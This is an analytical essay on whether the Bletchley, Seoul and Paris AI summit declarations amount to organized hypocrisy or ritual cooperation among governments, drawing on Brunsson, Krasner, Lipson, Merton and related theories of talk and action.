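# Organized hypocrisy and ritual cooperation in the AI summit declarations

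## The summit declarations and the question they raise

The AI summit declarations are non-binding texts that governments agreed at three international meetings on artificial intelligence, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The governments promised to cooperate on governing AI and, especially at the first two meetings, on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of them were also engaged in national AI competition, trying to put their own country ahead through subsidy, computing investment, export controls or lighter regulation.

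Social scientists use the term "organized hypocrisy" for a persistent inconsistency between words and deeds that arises from conflicting demands. The term does not imply that anybody lied. Whether it fits the summit declarations is open to dispute. The governments may have meant what they signed and been unable to agree on anything stronger, or they may have been preparing for stronger rules later.

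### Three summits, four texts

The UK hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was small, with about 100 participants according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included research and campaigning bodies as well as states, among them the Algorithmic Justice League and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists twenty-eight countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. The declaration drew attention largely because the list includes both the United States and China.

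China's part in the summit was limited, though. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, met in a smaller group to discuss testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not name China among the participants.

South Korea and the UK ran the second meeting together, and President Yoon Suk-yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired a virtual leaders' session on 21 May 2024 (Yang, 2024, *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration*). The leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration and annexed a statement of intent on safety science. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) lists as signatories the same ten countries and the EU that took part in the second-day session at Bletchley.

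A wider group of 27 countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The list adds Mexico and New Zealand to the Bletchley signatories but omits Brazil, China and Ireland. The Asia Business Daily counted delegations from only 21 countries and organizations at the ministerial session, including the United Nations. If that count is right, several governments endorsed the statement without sending a delegation to the session. Sixteen companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, but the summit declarations proper are the texts that governments agreed.

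France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organizer and more than 1,000 participants. The summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, or Paris Statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries on the day, and a later list has 61 signatories. China signed the statement, but the United States and the UK refused.

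| Text | Date | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand from October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, 61 signatories later | No | Yes |

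The Bletchley Declaration is the only one that both leading AI powers, the United States and China, signed. Anyone who suspects the declarations of giving cover to competition therefore has to specify the government and the text. A theory that explains American conduct after Seoul does not yet explain Chinese conduct, because China signed nothing there.

### What "non-binding" means

The governments knew in advance that the texts would have no legal force. The clearest evidence comes from the EU, whose member states must approve even non-binding instruments before the Commission can endorse them on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) shows that they approved the Bletchley text as a non-binding instrument on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement*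 (2024) contains the Commission's assurance that all three Seoul documents would also be non-binding. Member states handled the Paris Statement the same way.

"Non-binding" has a fairly settled core meaning in international law, but its limits are less clear. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, took up non-legally binding agreements because they have become so common. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) introduced the definition that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted: a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effects, under international law. The committee deliberately included "as such" because a non-binding text may still, for instance, help a court interpret a treaty or have binding effects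 under a participant's domestic law.

The declarations that governments signed at Bletchley and Seoul provide for no ratification, inspections or penalties. If a signatory does the opposite of what it promised, no other signatory can take it to court on the basis of the declaration alone. This is normal for soft law, the term for written international norms without legal force.

Endorsing a declaration can still have consequences for a government, even if the text is not binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reproduces a formal reservation that Italy entered in the Council minutes when the EU approved the Paris Statement. Italy reserved the right to decide later whether to join one initiative mentioned in the text, a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought a non-binding text could never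 be used against it. Italy was presumably worried about the awkwardness of having its own endorsement quoted back at it, rather than about a lawsuit. That awkwardness is a small case of reputational cost, which is a loss of standing with voters, other states, experts or firms because of something a government does. Without legal penalties, reputation is the main thing a signatory risks when it breaks its word.

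### Two demands on governments in 2023

In the months before the Bletchley summit, governments heard loud calls for restraint in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, who included prominent AI researchers and many people outside the field, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind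 and Anthropic.

The pressure to win was older and came largely from inside the state. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body requested by Congress, warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It advised caution about regulation and discussed export controls to keep technology with military uses from China and other adversaries. That same year, the British government published a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes both examples.

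This demand persisted up to the summit. Two days before it opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI so that America "leads the way in seizing the promise and managing the risks", a phrase quoted in LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*. Sunak wanted the UK to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

The last two examples show how hard it is to assign a government's statements to one demand or the other. Biden promised leadership in both safety and benefits. Sunak treated safety itself as something a country could be first in, and that idea was not new. Ritchie and colleagues trace the proposal for a London summit to a House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee had heard that British investment in AI was small compared with that of the United States and China, and it was looking for a "realistic role" for the country,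 such as convening other governments to discuss the ethics of AI. The 2023 summit answered calls for restraint, but it began at least in part as a plan for national advantage.

The governments' position is that safety, innovation and inclusivity do not conflict. In the Seoul Declaration they described the three as interrelated goals, and for much of AI policy this is reasonable. People are more willing to use systems they trust, and testing can help an industry as well as restrain it. The position is harder to defend for frontier AI, where the most prominent demand of 2023 was to slow or pause development. A government that did this alone would lose ground to its rivals, but one that refused would have to explain itself to the scientists who had asked. Real cooperation is the obvious way to avoid both problems, though announcing cooperation might ease them a little even if none followed.

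Both demands are visible in the Bletchley Declaration, which opens with "enormous global opportunities" and goes on to the potential for "catastrophic harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same pairing of promise and danger across UN, OECD and other documents, and treats it as one of the organizing principles of AI diplomacy. Diplomats seem to write about AI this way wherever they meet, which is a reason not to read too much into the pairing at Bletchley. Natorski also argues that although companies and charities now take part, states still decide what goes into soft law on AI and what happens to it afterwards. If so, it is fair to hold governments to the wording.

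### The question

Did cooperative wording let governments pursue national AI competition at less reputational cost than they would otherwise have paid?

The question requires comparing a government's position after the summit with what it would have been without one. A government might sign a declaration on AI safety and, months later, loosen its rules to attract AI companies. When researchers and opposition politicians complain, ministers can cite the declaration and say that they take the risks seriously and are working on them with their partners. Without the summit, they would have needed another answer, perhaps a weaker one. But critics can quote the declaration too, and a minister who promised to cooperate on safety may look worse for loosening the rules than one who never promised anything. We therefore need to ask which effect was larger, for which government and with which audience.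 The wording can protect a government from criticism even if its diplomats negotiated it in good faith.

This claim is easily confused with a weaker and much more common one, that the declarations achieved little. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) makes the weaker claim. It grants that each gathering "pushed the needle forward", but judges that non-binding, principles-based efforts look small beside the pace of the technology and the growing tension between states.

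Supporters can answer that the summits produced results. In a statement to the UK Parliament after Bletchley, the British government cited a scientific report on frontier AI, led by Bengio, the safety policies that leading companies had published, and its new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models.

That argument doesn't address whether the declarations protected governments' reputations. A declaration that achieved nothing may also have protected no one, because hardly anybody outside the field had heard of it. A summit with real results could protect governments well, since ministers could point to those results when critics asked about everything else. Showing that the declarations' words reduced the reputational damage of competing requires evidence about criticism: who criticized a government for its AI policy, how the government replied, and whether the reply worked.

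### Who has argued something similar

The closest argument is probably in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni 2024), which appeared four months before the Paris summit. Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, uses the phrase "AI summit pageantry" for high-profile gatherings that often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. Csernatoni argues that without a binding global treaty on AI, states, international organizations and companies compete to set standards that suit them, and that the summits are a symptom of this competition. Their symbolic gestures risk obscuring the need for enforceable rules. Without such rules, governments and companies can push ahead with little oversight, above all in military uses and mass surveillance, which may lead to a race to the bottom.

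The step about obscuring comes closest to organized hypocrisy, because there the declarations do some harm beyond being weak. Csernatoni does not develop it very far, and neither identifies whom the pageantry misleads nor gives an example of a government that escaped criticism because of a declaration. The "arms race" in the essay's title is also mainly a race to write the rules for AI, whereas the competition at issue here is over the technology itself. Csernatoni does not oppose summits as such and calls Bletchley an essential step, but complains that summits have yet to lead to binding agreements.

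Critics writing after the Paris summit saw less emphasis on safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a meeting about "signalling commitment to accelerating AI", with discussion of risk pushed out to hotels and a back room. Alanoca and Okolo see a shift in Paris, and then at the New Delhi summit of February 2026, from governance and safety towards the projection of "national AI champions". If they are right, by 2025 governments' words had begun to match their actions more closely. A theory of hypocrisy needs a gap between the two, so it may fit Bletchley and Seoul better than the later summits.

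None of these four critics draws on the two scholars most closely associated with the term organized hypocrisy: Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organization theorist, and Stephen Krasner, an American international relations scholar. This report therefore makes its own attempt to apply their theories to the summit declarations, using the public record, and neither scholar is responsible for the result.

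## Organized hypocrisy in organizations and in world politics

### Brunsson's theory

Brunsson developed his theory from studies of Swedish municipalities, where politicians made many decisions that nobody carried out. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he suspected that this bothered researchers more than it bothered the politicians.

The argument starts from an organization's dependence on outsiders for money, goods, services or people. Most organizations win that support by showing that they share the outsiders' values. This is fairly easy when the outsiders agree, which a company can sometimes arrange by choosing its market. A government can't choose its constituents, so it has to keep the support of groups whose demands contradict each other, such as voters who want more services and voters who refuse to pay more tax.

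A government could try to satisfy groups with conflicting demands through contradictory actions, but that is expensive, and any large project needs many people to agree on one plan. Contradictory words cost much less. Brunsson therefore separates three outputs of an organization: talk (what its members say), decision (what they formally decide) and action (what the organization produces or does). The 1986 article calls the last of these "products". Politicians can please one group with a speech, another with a vote and a third with a building. Brunsson expects them to do this when they have no easier way to meet conflicting demands.

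His main example is a city that could afford only one of the many large investments its voters wanted. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects and put a new school at the top. In the campaign they promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the projects again and put the school second from last, ahead of only a project that the city had formally approved before the election. A month later they passed a budget that left out both but included two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. Over the following year the city carried out only one of the four, a new town hall.

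The school's supporters got a campaign promise, the supporters of four other projects got a line in the budget, and the town hall's supporters got a building. The shortage of money explains why the city built only one thing, but not why the politicians campaigned for a school and the city then built a town hall. Brunsson's explanation is that when council debates don't bind the people who carry out projects, those people can follow their own preferences, which also makes the projects more likely to get finished.

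The example is vivid, but it doesn't show whether words protect a politician's reputation, which matters for the summits. Brunsson infers what the lists were for from the order of events, and offers no evidence about how the school's supporters reacted. They may have felt that the politicians had taken them seriously, or they may have felt cheated and voted accordingly next time, and we would have to ask them to find out.

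Brunsson suggests that advocating one policy can help an organization carry out the opposite one. Socialist governments often seem to find it easier than conservative ones to carry out conservative policies, such as holding down wages to fight inflation, and the reverse also seems to hold. Sweden's most extensive nationalization of industry happened under a liberal government, which took office in the late 1970s after 44 years of socialist rule. Brunsson says a need for hypocrisy may explain such paradoxes, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a government facing a wave of failing companies might nationalize them whatever its ideology.

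### Four ways to keep politics apart from action

A city that only displayed its citizens' disagreements would never build anything. Brunsson found that local governments deal with this by separating politics, meaning open conflict between views, from getting things done. They can separate the two by time, issue, environment (the outsiders they are dealing with) or subunit. Most of his examples come from the city with the town hall, which he calls Runtown and whose record he examined over eight years.

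Runtown separated debate from action over time, alternating between periods of conflict and agreement during the 1970s. In periods of conflict, the politicians debated intensely, decided to construct a building and then decided not to, and got almost nothing done. In periods of agreement, projects went ahead, but the politicians complained that they had too few chances to show their differences. Frustration with each kind of period led to the other.

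Local governments also handle some issues through open conflict and others through consensus. Politicians fight in public over taxes, charges and welfare payments, where a majority vote is normally enough to carry out a decision. On city planning they look for consensus, because a complicated project can stall if a large minority opposes it. Runtown waited seven years to expand. A majority always supported building in some direction, but the direction kept changing, and work started only once almost everyone agreed.

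The third separation depends on whom the politicians are facing. Swedish municipalities negotiate with companies in special committees that meet in private, where party quarrels are out of place. Before elections, politicians in the same municipalities show the public far more disagreement. When organized groups protest or occupy buildings, politicians tend to unite and rely on their officials' expert arguments.

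Finally, a government can give politics and action to different subunits. The city council debates in public, while the executive and its committees normally meet in private. Some Runtown politicians sat on both bodies. They supported some decisions in the executive, where they thought it important to get things done, and voted against the same decisions in the council, where they thought their job was to show disagreement.

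In AI diplomacy, the last two separations could mean that a technology minister negotiates a declaration with foreign colleagues and safety researchers, while a trade or defence ministry that answers to other people plans subsidies and export controls. Nobody would have to lie or even hold inconsistent opinions. Brunsson argues that in any organization with fairly independent departments, inconsistency arises even if no individual is inconsistent.

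Brunsson also distinguishes two ways of connecting political decisions to action. In the first, implementation, politicians decide first and expect administrators to follow. This leaves plenty of room for debate, but administrators who dislike the decision have strong means of resisting it. In the second, legitimation, administrators start with something they have done or want to do and ask politicians to approve it. This involves little debate, and the action is likely to happen. Brunsson expects politicians to choose implementation when the action is simple, such as paying out money, or when they don't much want it to happen. On this view, a promise to begin something new deserves more suspicion than one that describes work already under way, although the latter may add very little.

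### Decoupling and counter-coupling

Decoupling is a lasting gap between stated policy and practice in which neither drives the other. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal structures to look legitimate, and shield their daily work from those structures. For example, a company might open an affirmative action office that has no effect on its hiring.

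In counter-coupling, by contrast, words and deeds are linked, because talk or decisions in one direction make action in the opposite direction easier. The term comes from the political scientist Michael Lipson, who uses it for an idea that Brunsson spelled out in the 2002 edition of his book *The Organization of Hypocrisy*. Lipson applies it mainly in a 2007 article on United Nations peacekeeping. *The Anti-Mercenary Norm and United Nations' Use of Private Military and Security Companies* (Bures and Cusumano, 2021) credits that article as the first to apply the notion of hypocrisy to peacekeeping. Lipson's 2006 conference paper, *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, contains the same material and also covers nuclear weapons.

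Two of the peacekeeping cases show what counter-coupling would look like. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to enlarge its peacekeeping force, but member states then declined to send the troops. In Bosnia, the Council declared Srebrenica and five other cities "safe areas" and authorized 7,600 soldiers to protect them, even though the force's commander had estimated that deterring attacks would take 34,000. The massacre at Srebrenica followed. Lipson argues that in both cases the vote relieved the pressure on governments to act, which made it easier for them to do little.

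Lipson rejects the explanation that the Council miscalculated in Bosnia and expected the UN flag to deter attackers, because Bosnian Serb forces had already defied UN troops escorting relief convoys. The argument that governments mainly wanted to be seen to act rests largely on the judgement of writers who studied the two crises, which is reasonable but not decisive evidence.

If talk and action were merely decoupled, governments would have stayed out of Rwanda just as easily without the resolution. Counter-coupling implies that without the resolution, demands for intervention would have kept growing and inaction would have become more embarrassing. Nobody can test this directly, but evidence that criticism eased after the vote, or that governments answered their critics by citing it, would favour counter-coupling.

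Talk might also influence action. Organizations sometimes act against their own ambitious talk to compensate for it, a pattern that *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* (2017) calls "reverse coupling". For instance, a minister who had promised a great deal on AI safety might loosen some rules to reassure industry. The promise would then have helped to cause the competition as well as hide it.

### Krasner's rulers

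Krasner borrowed the term organized hypocrisy from Brunsson and applied it to different actors. *Sovereignty* (1999) focuses on rulers who want to stay in power. These rulers frequently violate long-standing international norms, above all the norm that a state has the right to exclude outside authority from its territory. Krasner concludes that differences in power and interest explain states' behavior better than norms do.

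*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001), a later article, gives the clearest account of the reasoning. It contrasts a "logic of appropriateness", in which people do what the norms for their role require, with a "logic of consequences", in which they do what gets them the result they want. The logic of consequences usually prevails in world politics because some states can coerce others and no higher authority can stop them. Leaders still need the norms because they must appeal to several constituencies at home and abroad that don't share the same values, and Krasner writes that organized hypocrisy is "irresistible" for leaders in this position.

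Greece is one of his examples. It gained recognition as an independent state in 1832. In 1897 it lost a war with Turkey and could no longer pay its foreign debts. To obtain new loans, it accepted a commission appointed by the major powers. The commission had absolute control over the revenues needed to pay the debts, including customs duties and the state monopolies on salt, matches and playing cards. One member of the Greek parliament argued that this suspended the country's independence, but diplomats still treated Greece as a sovereign state.

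Krasner's *Organized Hypocrisy in nineteenth-century East Asia* describes a general pattern in which actors violate rules in practice without challenging their legitimacy. The theory therefore doesn't apply to a government that openly rejects a norm, however much harm its conduct does. The American refusal to sign the declaration in Paris looks more like open rejection than hypocrisy, at least with regard to that text.

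Human rights agreements are probably Krasner's closest parallel to the summit declarations, because many of them have weak monitoring or none. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 UN human rights instruments and the United States six, but these counts were a poor guide to how the two governments treated their citizens. Krasner suggests that rulers who don't intend to honour an agreement may join it out of pure cynicism, to convince third parties, or because they think signing is what a modern state does. The last motive involves little calculation, so it fits a bit awkwardly with a theory of calculating rulers.

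Krasner thinks some governments mean what they sign. The members of the European Convention on Human Rights accepted a court whose decisions could bind them, and he attributes this to a real commitment to the convention's principles. West Germany, whose democratic record had been shaky, was among the strongest supporters. Accepting strong enforcement is much better evidence of a government's intentions than signing a text without enforcement, which sincere and cynical governments can both do with little risk.

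### Chosen or unintended

In Krasner's theory, a ruler knowingly chooses the gap between words and deeds. In Brunsson's, the gap can arise because separate parts of an organization respond to separate demands. Lipson thinks Krasner's theory works best where a small central group makes the decisions, as in national security policy, and Brunsson's works best for sprawling bodies such as the UN. Which theory applies affects how much blame is appropriate, because calling someone a hypocrite ordinarily assumes a single mind that controls both speech and conduct, and an organization may have no such mind.

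The UN's dealings with private security companies illustrate unintended organized hypocrisy fairly well. A UN working group on mercenaries has long condemned these companies, while other parts of the UN have hired them. Bures and Cusumano counted negative terms about the companies in the working group's reports since 2008, which total more than 418,000 words, and checked each term in context. They compared the results with UN spending on private security from 2008 to 2019 and found that the criticism stayed harsh while the hiring grew. In 2011 the Secretary-General acknowledged that the UN used armed guards as a last resort, and official guidelines followed. These steps narrowed the gap between the UN's criticism and its hiring but did not close it.

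One weakness of Bures and Cusumano's design, which they partly acknowledge, is that most UN bodies said almost nothing about private security, so the "talk" in the study comes mainly from one small group whose mandate concerns mercenaries. The study illustrates well how an organization can contradict itself through its subunits. It doesn't show that the condemnation made the hiring any easier, and Bures and Cusumano describe the result as decoupling.

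AI policy seems to fall between Lipson's two types of case. Heads of government attended or chaired parts of the summits, and they also make the final decisions on national security. But ministries with their own concerns do much of the work on both the summits and national security. Evidence that the same people approved a declaration and a competitive policy that contradicted it would support Krasner's version, while evidence that the two came from offices that barely consulted each other would support Brunsson's.

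### The disarmament promise in Article VI

The two versions can be compared on a case with a much longer record, the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes the United States, Russia, China, the UK and France as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article VI, all members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The nuclear powers reaffirmed this commitment in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and again in 2000, when a review conference agreed on thirteen practical steps.

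Lipson compared these promises with military plans as they stood in 2005 and 2006, and found that all five nuclear powers intended to keep their weapons for the foreseeable future. Russia was reducing its stockpile but developing a new land-based missile and a new class of missile submarine. The British government had reportedly decided to replace its Trident submarines. The United States planned to have 1,700 to 2,200 warheads deployed in 2012, and its navy planned to start replacing its missile submarines in 2029.

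The American government denied any inconsistency. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the country fully complied with Article VI. He cited the end of the Cold War arms race, a moratorium on nuclear testing, and reductions in American weapons. Lipson replies that Rademaker took disarmament to mean fewer weapons, whereas the goal was to have none. Lipson accepts, though, that the United States may have complied in a strict legal sense. Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline, so a government can keep its arsenal for decades and still claim to be keeping its word. Governments that sign loosely worded declarations can make similar claims.

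Lipson thinks Krasner's version fits better because a small, secretive group in each country makes nuclear strategy. This seems only partly right to me.

Diplomats reaffirmed the promise to disarm at review conferences while defence ministries planned the submarines, the kind of division between subunits that Brunsson describes. But heads of government are responsible for both, and the gap between the promise and the plans came up at a review conference every five years. They must have known about it and tolerated it, even if some of them sincerely hoped for disarmament one day.

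The negotiating history gives some support to the stronger claim that the promise also made it easier to keep the weapons. Non-aligned governments made linking non-proliferation to disarmament a priority in the early talks of 1964, and they pressed the point again when the United States proposed a draft in 1965 with no disarmament article. The Soviet Union also resisted the link. Lipson concludes that without Article VI many developing countries would have found it politically difficult to join. This is better evidence than Brunsson has for the town hall, since it identifies an audience, what that audience demanded and what it did in return. But strictly, it shows only that the promise made the treaty easier to obtain. The nuclear powers would presumably have kept their weapons without it, though perhaps with more nuclear-armed rivals and more criticism.

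### Hypocrisy that keeps an institution working

If the nuclear powers were not going to disarm soon, the realistic alternative to a hypocritical treaty may have been a much weaker treaty or none. Lipson therefore argues that organized hypocrisy stabilized the arrangement and helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. At the 2005 review conference, the United States declined to acknowledge a continuing commitment to the thirteen steps. This brought its stated position closer to its actions, and Lipson worried that the change would endanger the treaty.

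Peacekeeping offers a similar example. In March 2005 UN troops in the Congo, supported by an attack helicopter, killed as many as 60 militia fighters in an offensive operation. That year, many delegations on a UN committee insisted that peacekeepers should act only with the parties' consent, stay impartial and use force only in self-defence. Repeating the old principles may have helped governments accept operations that broke them. Whether that was good depends partly on the operations, and there were reports of civilian casualties.

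Grant (1997) defends a related view in *Hypocrisy and Integrity*, that hypocrisy can be constructive and that strictly principled behaviour can be destructive. Bures and Cusumano, by contrast, warn that the UN's inconsistency over private security threatens its credibility as a promoter of norms. Suzanne Dovi, a political theorist, argues in *Making the world safe for hypocrisy* (2001) that political hypocrisy can weaken commitment to human rights, and that condemning it can revive that commitment. Finding organized hypocrisy at the AI summits would therefore not settle whether the summits did more good than harm. For example, a declaration that neither the United States nor China fully honoured might still have kept their officials talking.

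### Failure and tragic compromise

Grant reserves the term "hypocrisy" for people who profess principles they have no intention of following, and excludes those who try to live up to their principles and fall short. A government that promised to test frontier models and then couldn't recruit enough engineers would not be hypocritical in Grant's sense.

Dovi adds the "tragic compromiser", who sincerely holds two principles but cannot honour both. In Lipson's summary, a "vicious hypocrite" instead acts against stated values although alternatives are available, consciously deceives others, and aims to profit at their expense. A government that wanted to slow AI development but feared that a less careful rival would take the lead might qualify as a tragic compromiser, though that description might also suit its interests.

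Even well-documented cases are hard to classify. Dovi judged that American officials were hypocritical when they cited international norms to justify NATO's 1999 intervention in Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorized. Lipson considers the same case a clear tragic compromise, and thinks that Dovi underestimated the domestic constraints on the Clinton administration and misunderstood the law on the use of force. Given this disagreement, scholars are unlikely to agree about the sincerity of ministers at an AI summit.

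Lipson avoids the problem by defining organized hypocrisy without reference to sincerity. This makes the term easier to apply, but also easier to apply too widely, since almost every government faces conflicting pressures and falls short of some promise. Dovi's question about available alternatives helps guard against this, and answering it requires only a judgement about what a government could have done, not access to anyone's private thoughts.

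### Four conditions for a verdict

These theories suggest four conditions for judging a government's conduct after a summit. The first three together would support calling that conduct organized hypocrisy, and the fourth is needed only for the stronger claim of counter-coupling.

1. **Conflicting demands.** The government needed support from groups that wanted incompatible things. The calls for restraint and for national advantage in 2023 make this plausible in general, but the pressures differed between countries. A signatory with no frontier AI industry had less reason to compete, so its good behaviour would tell us little.

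2. **A lasting gap between words and deeds.** The government kept affirming the promise, or at least didn't withdraw it, while repeatedly acting against it. The promise must also be definite enough for some conduct to contradict it. Only fifteen months separated Bletchley from Paris, a short time compared with the decades behind Article VI, so any finding of persistence has to be tentative.

3. **No better explanation in a change of government or in inability.** In Brunsson's city the same politicians promoted the school and then demoted it. The United States and the UK both changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits, and it would be unfair to call a new leader hypocritical for dropping a predecessor's promise. Inability covers a lack of money, legal power or willing partners, but only where the government had no reasonable alternative that was closer to its word.

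4. **Words that made the deeds easier.** There should be signs that the declaration reduced the criticism or resistance that a competitive policy would otherwise have met. If ministers cited it in answer to critics, that alone would show only that they hoped it would protect them; the critics must also have softened or lost support. It would count against the claim if critics gained support by quoting the declaration.

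## Ritual cooperation, symbolic compliance and cheap talk

Organized hypocrisy requires actions that contradict words. But governments can also sign a declaration, do nothing contrary to it, and still achieve nothing by it. Ritual cooperation, symbolic compliance and cheap talk all describe that outcome. They are easy to confuse when used as insults, but evidence for one can be evidence against another.

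### Keeping the forms

In ritual cooperation, governments keep up forms of joint activity, such as meeting, signing and reporting, as ends in themselves or for what these forms signify, regardless of what they achieve. No single author seems to have coined the phrase. It is a label for a family of arguments, the oldest of which come from sociology and were not about diplomacy.

*Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton 1938) distinguishes the goals a culture promotes from the means it permits. Conformists accept both. Innovators want the goal but use forbidden means, like a wrestler who wins by secretly injuring an opponent. Retreatists drop both, and rebels try to replace both. Ritualists give up the goal as out of reach but keep following the rules, like Merton's bureaucrat, who treats procedure as an end in itself.

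Most of the article is about people who break rules to get rich, so Merton says fairly little about ritualism, but two remarks are useful for understanding summits. The categories describe how someone behaves in a particular role, so a government could be a ritualist at summits and entirely serious about AI safety at home. Merton also notes that ritualists often keep claiming that the forms serve the goal, and that ritual has gone furthest when nobody makes that claim any more.

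Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain ceremony differently, without assuming that anyone has given up on anything. In their account of decoupling, outsiders regard certain structures as the proper way to do things, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. For example, a company looks negligent if it has no safety department and prudent if it employs economists, even if nobody reads or believes their analyses. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they made the decision properly. Organizations that adopt the approved structures also find it easier to get money and support.

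The approved structures often get in the way of practical work or contradict each other. An organization could refuse to adopt them, but it would lose support. It could admit that they are for show, but that would defeat their purpose. It could promise reform, but that would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. A declaration that promises future work on AI rules makes the same concession, which critics can use. Meyer and Rowan think most organizations instead decouple structure from work and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap. Goals become vague, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Data on results become scarce, and members put on elaborate displays of confidence. Outsiders often go along with this, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees tend to accept credentials at face value.

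Meyer and Rowan expect ceremony mainly where results are hard to measure. A customer can inspect a car, but proving that a school has produced a bad graduate is much harder. International cooperation on AI safety is more like schooling, because nobody can count the accidents a summit prevented. The theory therefore predicts a good deal of ceremony at AI summits even if every minister is sincere.

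Meyer and Rowan also don't regard ceremony as fraud. People who publicly commit themselves to an organization often work hard behind the scenes to keep it from embarrassment, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether ceremonial organizations are good for society overall. Some scholars of international relations are more positive. *The return of ritual in international relations* (Kustermans and Svensson, 2022) describes a wave of recent articles that apply ritual theory to security and other subjects. *Editors selection by Maria Mälksoo* includes work on how rituals hold emotional communities together, and on colonial apologies, in which states both accept responsibility and limit it. On this view, a meeting at which American and Chinese officials sign the same document might do some good simply because they were seen signing it, though it would still be ritual cooperation.

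### Ritualism in the UN's human rights review

The closest application to intergovernmental meetings is probably the work of Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking, two Australian legal scholars, on the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records. Each of the 193 members is reviewed once every four and a half years. Its government submits a report, takes questions and recommendations from other governments, and states which recommendations it accepts. At the next review, it has to report on what it did about them.

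Charlesworth and Larking borrow the category of ritualism from Merton. In Allegra Lab's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book* (2015), they explain that ritualism can mean taking part in the reports and meetings while being indifferent to better protection of human rights, or even reluctant about it. No country had refused to take part at the time, which is consistent with ritualism, since attending a review is much easier than reforming a police force. But Charlesworth and Larking deny that ritualism is necessarily a failure. A government that joined for the wrong reasons still has to account for itself regularly in public, and this can affect what it does.

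There is some evidence that reviewers respond to states' human rights records rather than just performing a ritual. *State human rights performance and recommendations under the universal periodic review* (2019) finds that states with worse records on civil and political rights generally receive more recommendations, even after controlling for other factors. The pattern for women's rights is similar. This doesn't tell us whether governments act on the recommendations.

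The summit declarations contain no comparable procedure. No signatory has to report to the others on how it carried out the commitments made at Bletchley or Seoul, and no government examines another's record. If Charlesworth and Larking are right about why ritualism can do some good, the AI summits lack the reporting and review that could make their meetings useful.

Ritual cooperation, unlike organized hypocrisy, doesn't require a government to act against what it says. A government with no AI industry could attend every summit out of habit without being hypocritical. A government could also engage in both, if it used the meetings to placate one group while racing to develop AI to please another.

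### Institutions that governments design to be empty

Merton's ritualists lose sight of the goal. By contrast, in a 2020 article on global environmental politics, the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov describes "empty institutions", international bodies that governments deliberately design to be unable to deliver results.

One of the cases is the United Nations Forum on Forests. Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and years of further talks did not produce one. In 2000 they created the Forum, which is open to every UN member. In Dimitrov's account, its mandate left it unable to make or implement policy, which is why opponents of a treaty could accept it. In 2007 its members agreed on an explicitly non-binding instrument on forests.

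Dimitrov argues that governments created such a body because they had come to feel that a serious environmental problem called for some international institution, and because returning with nothing would have looked bad. An empty institution can hide the failure of a negotiation. It can also act as a decoy by taking the place of an effective institution and so relieving the pressure to build one. The decoy argument is very close to counter-coupling.

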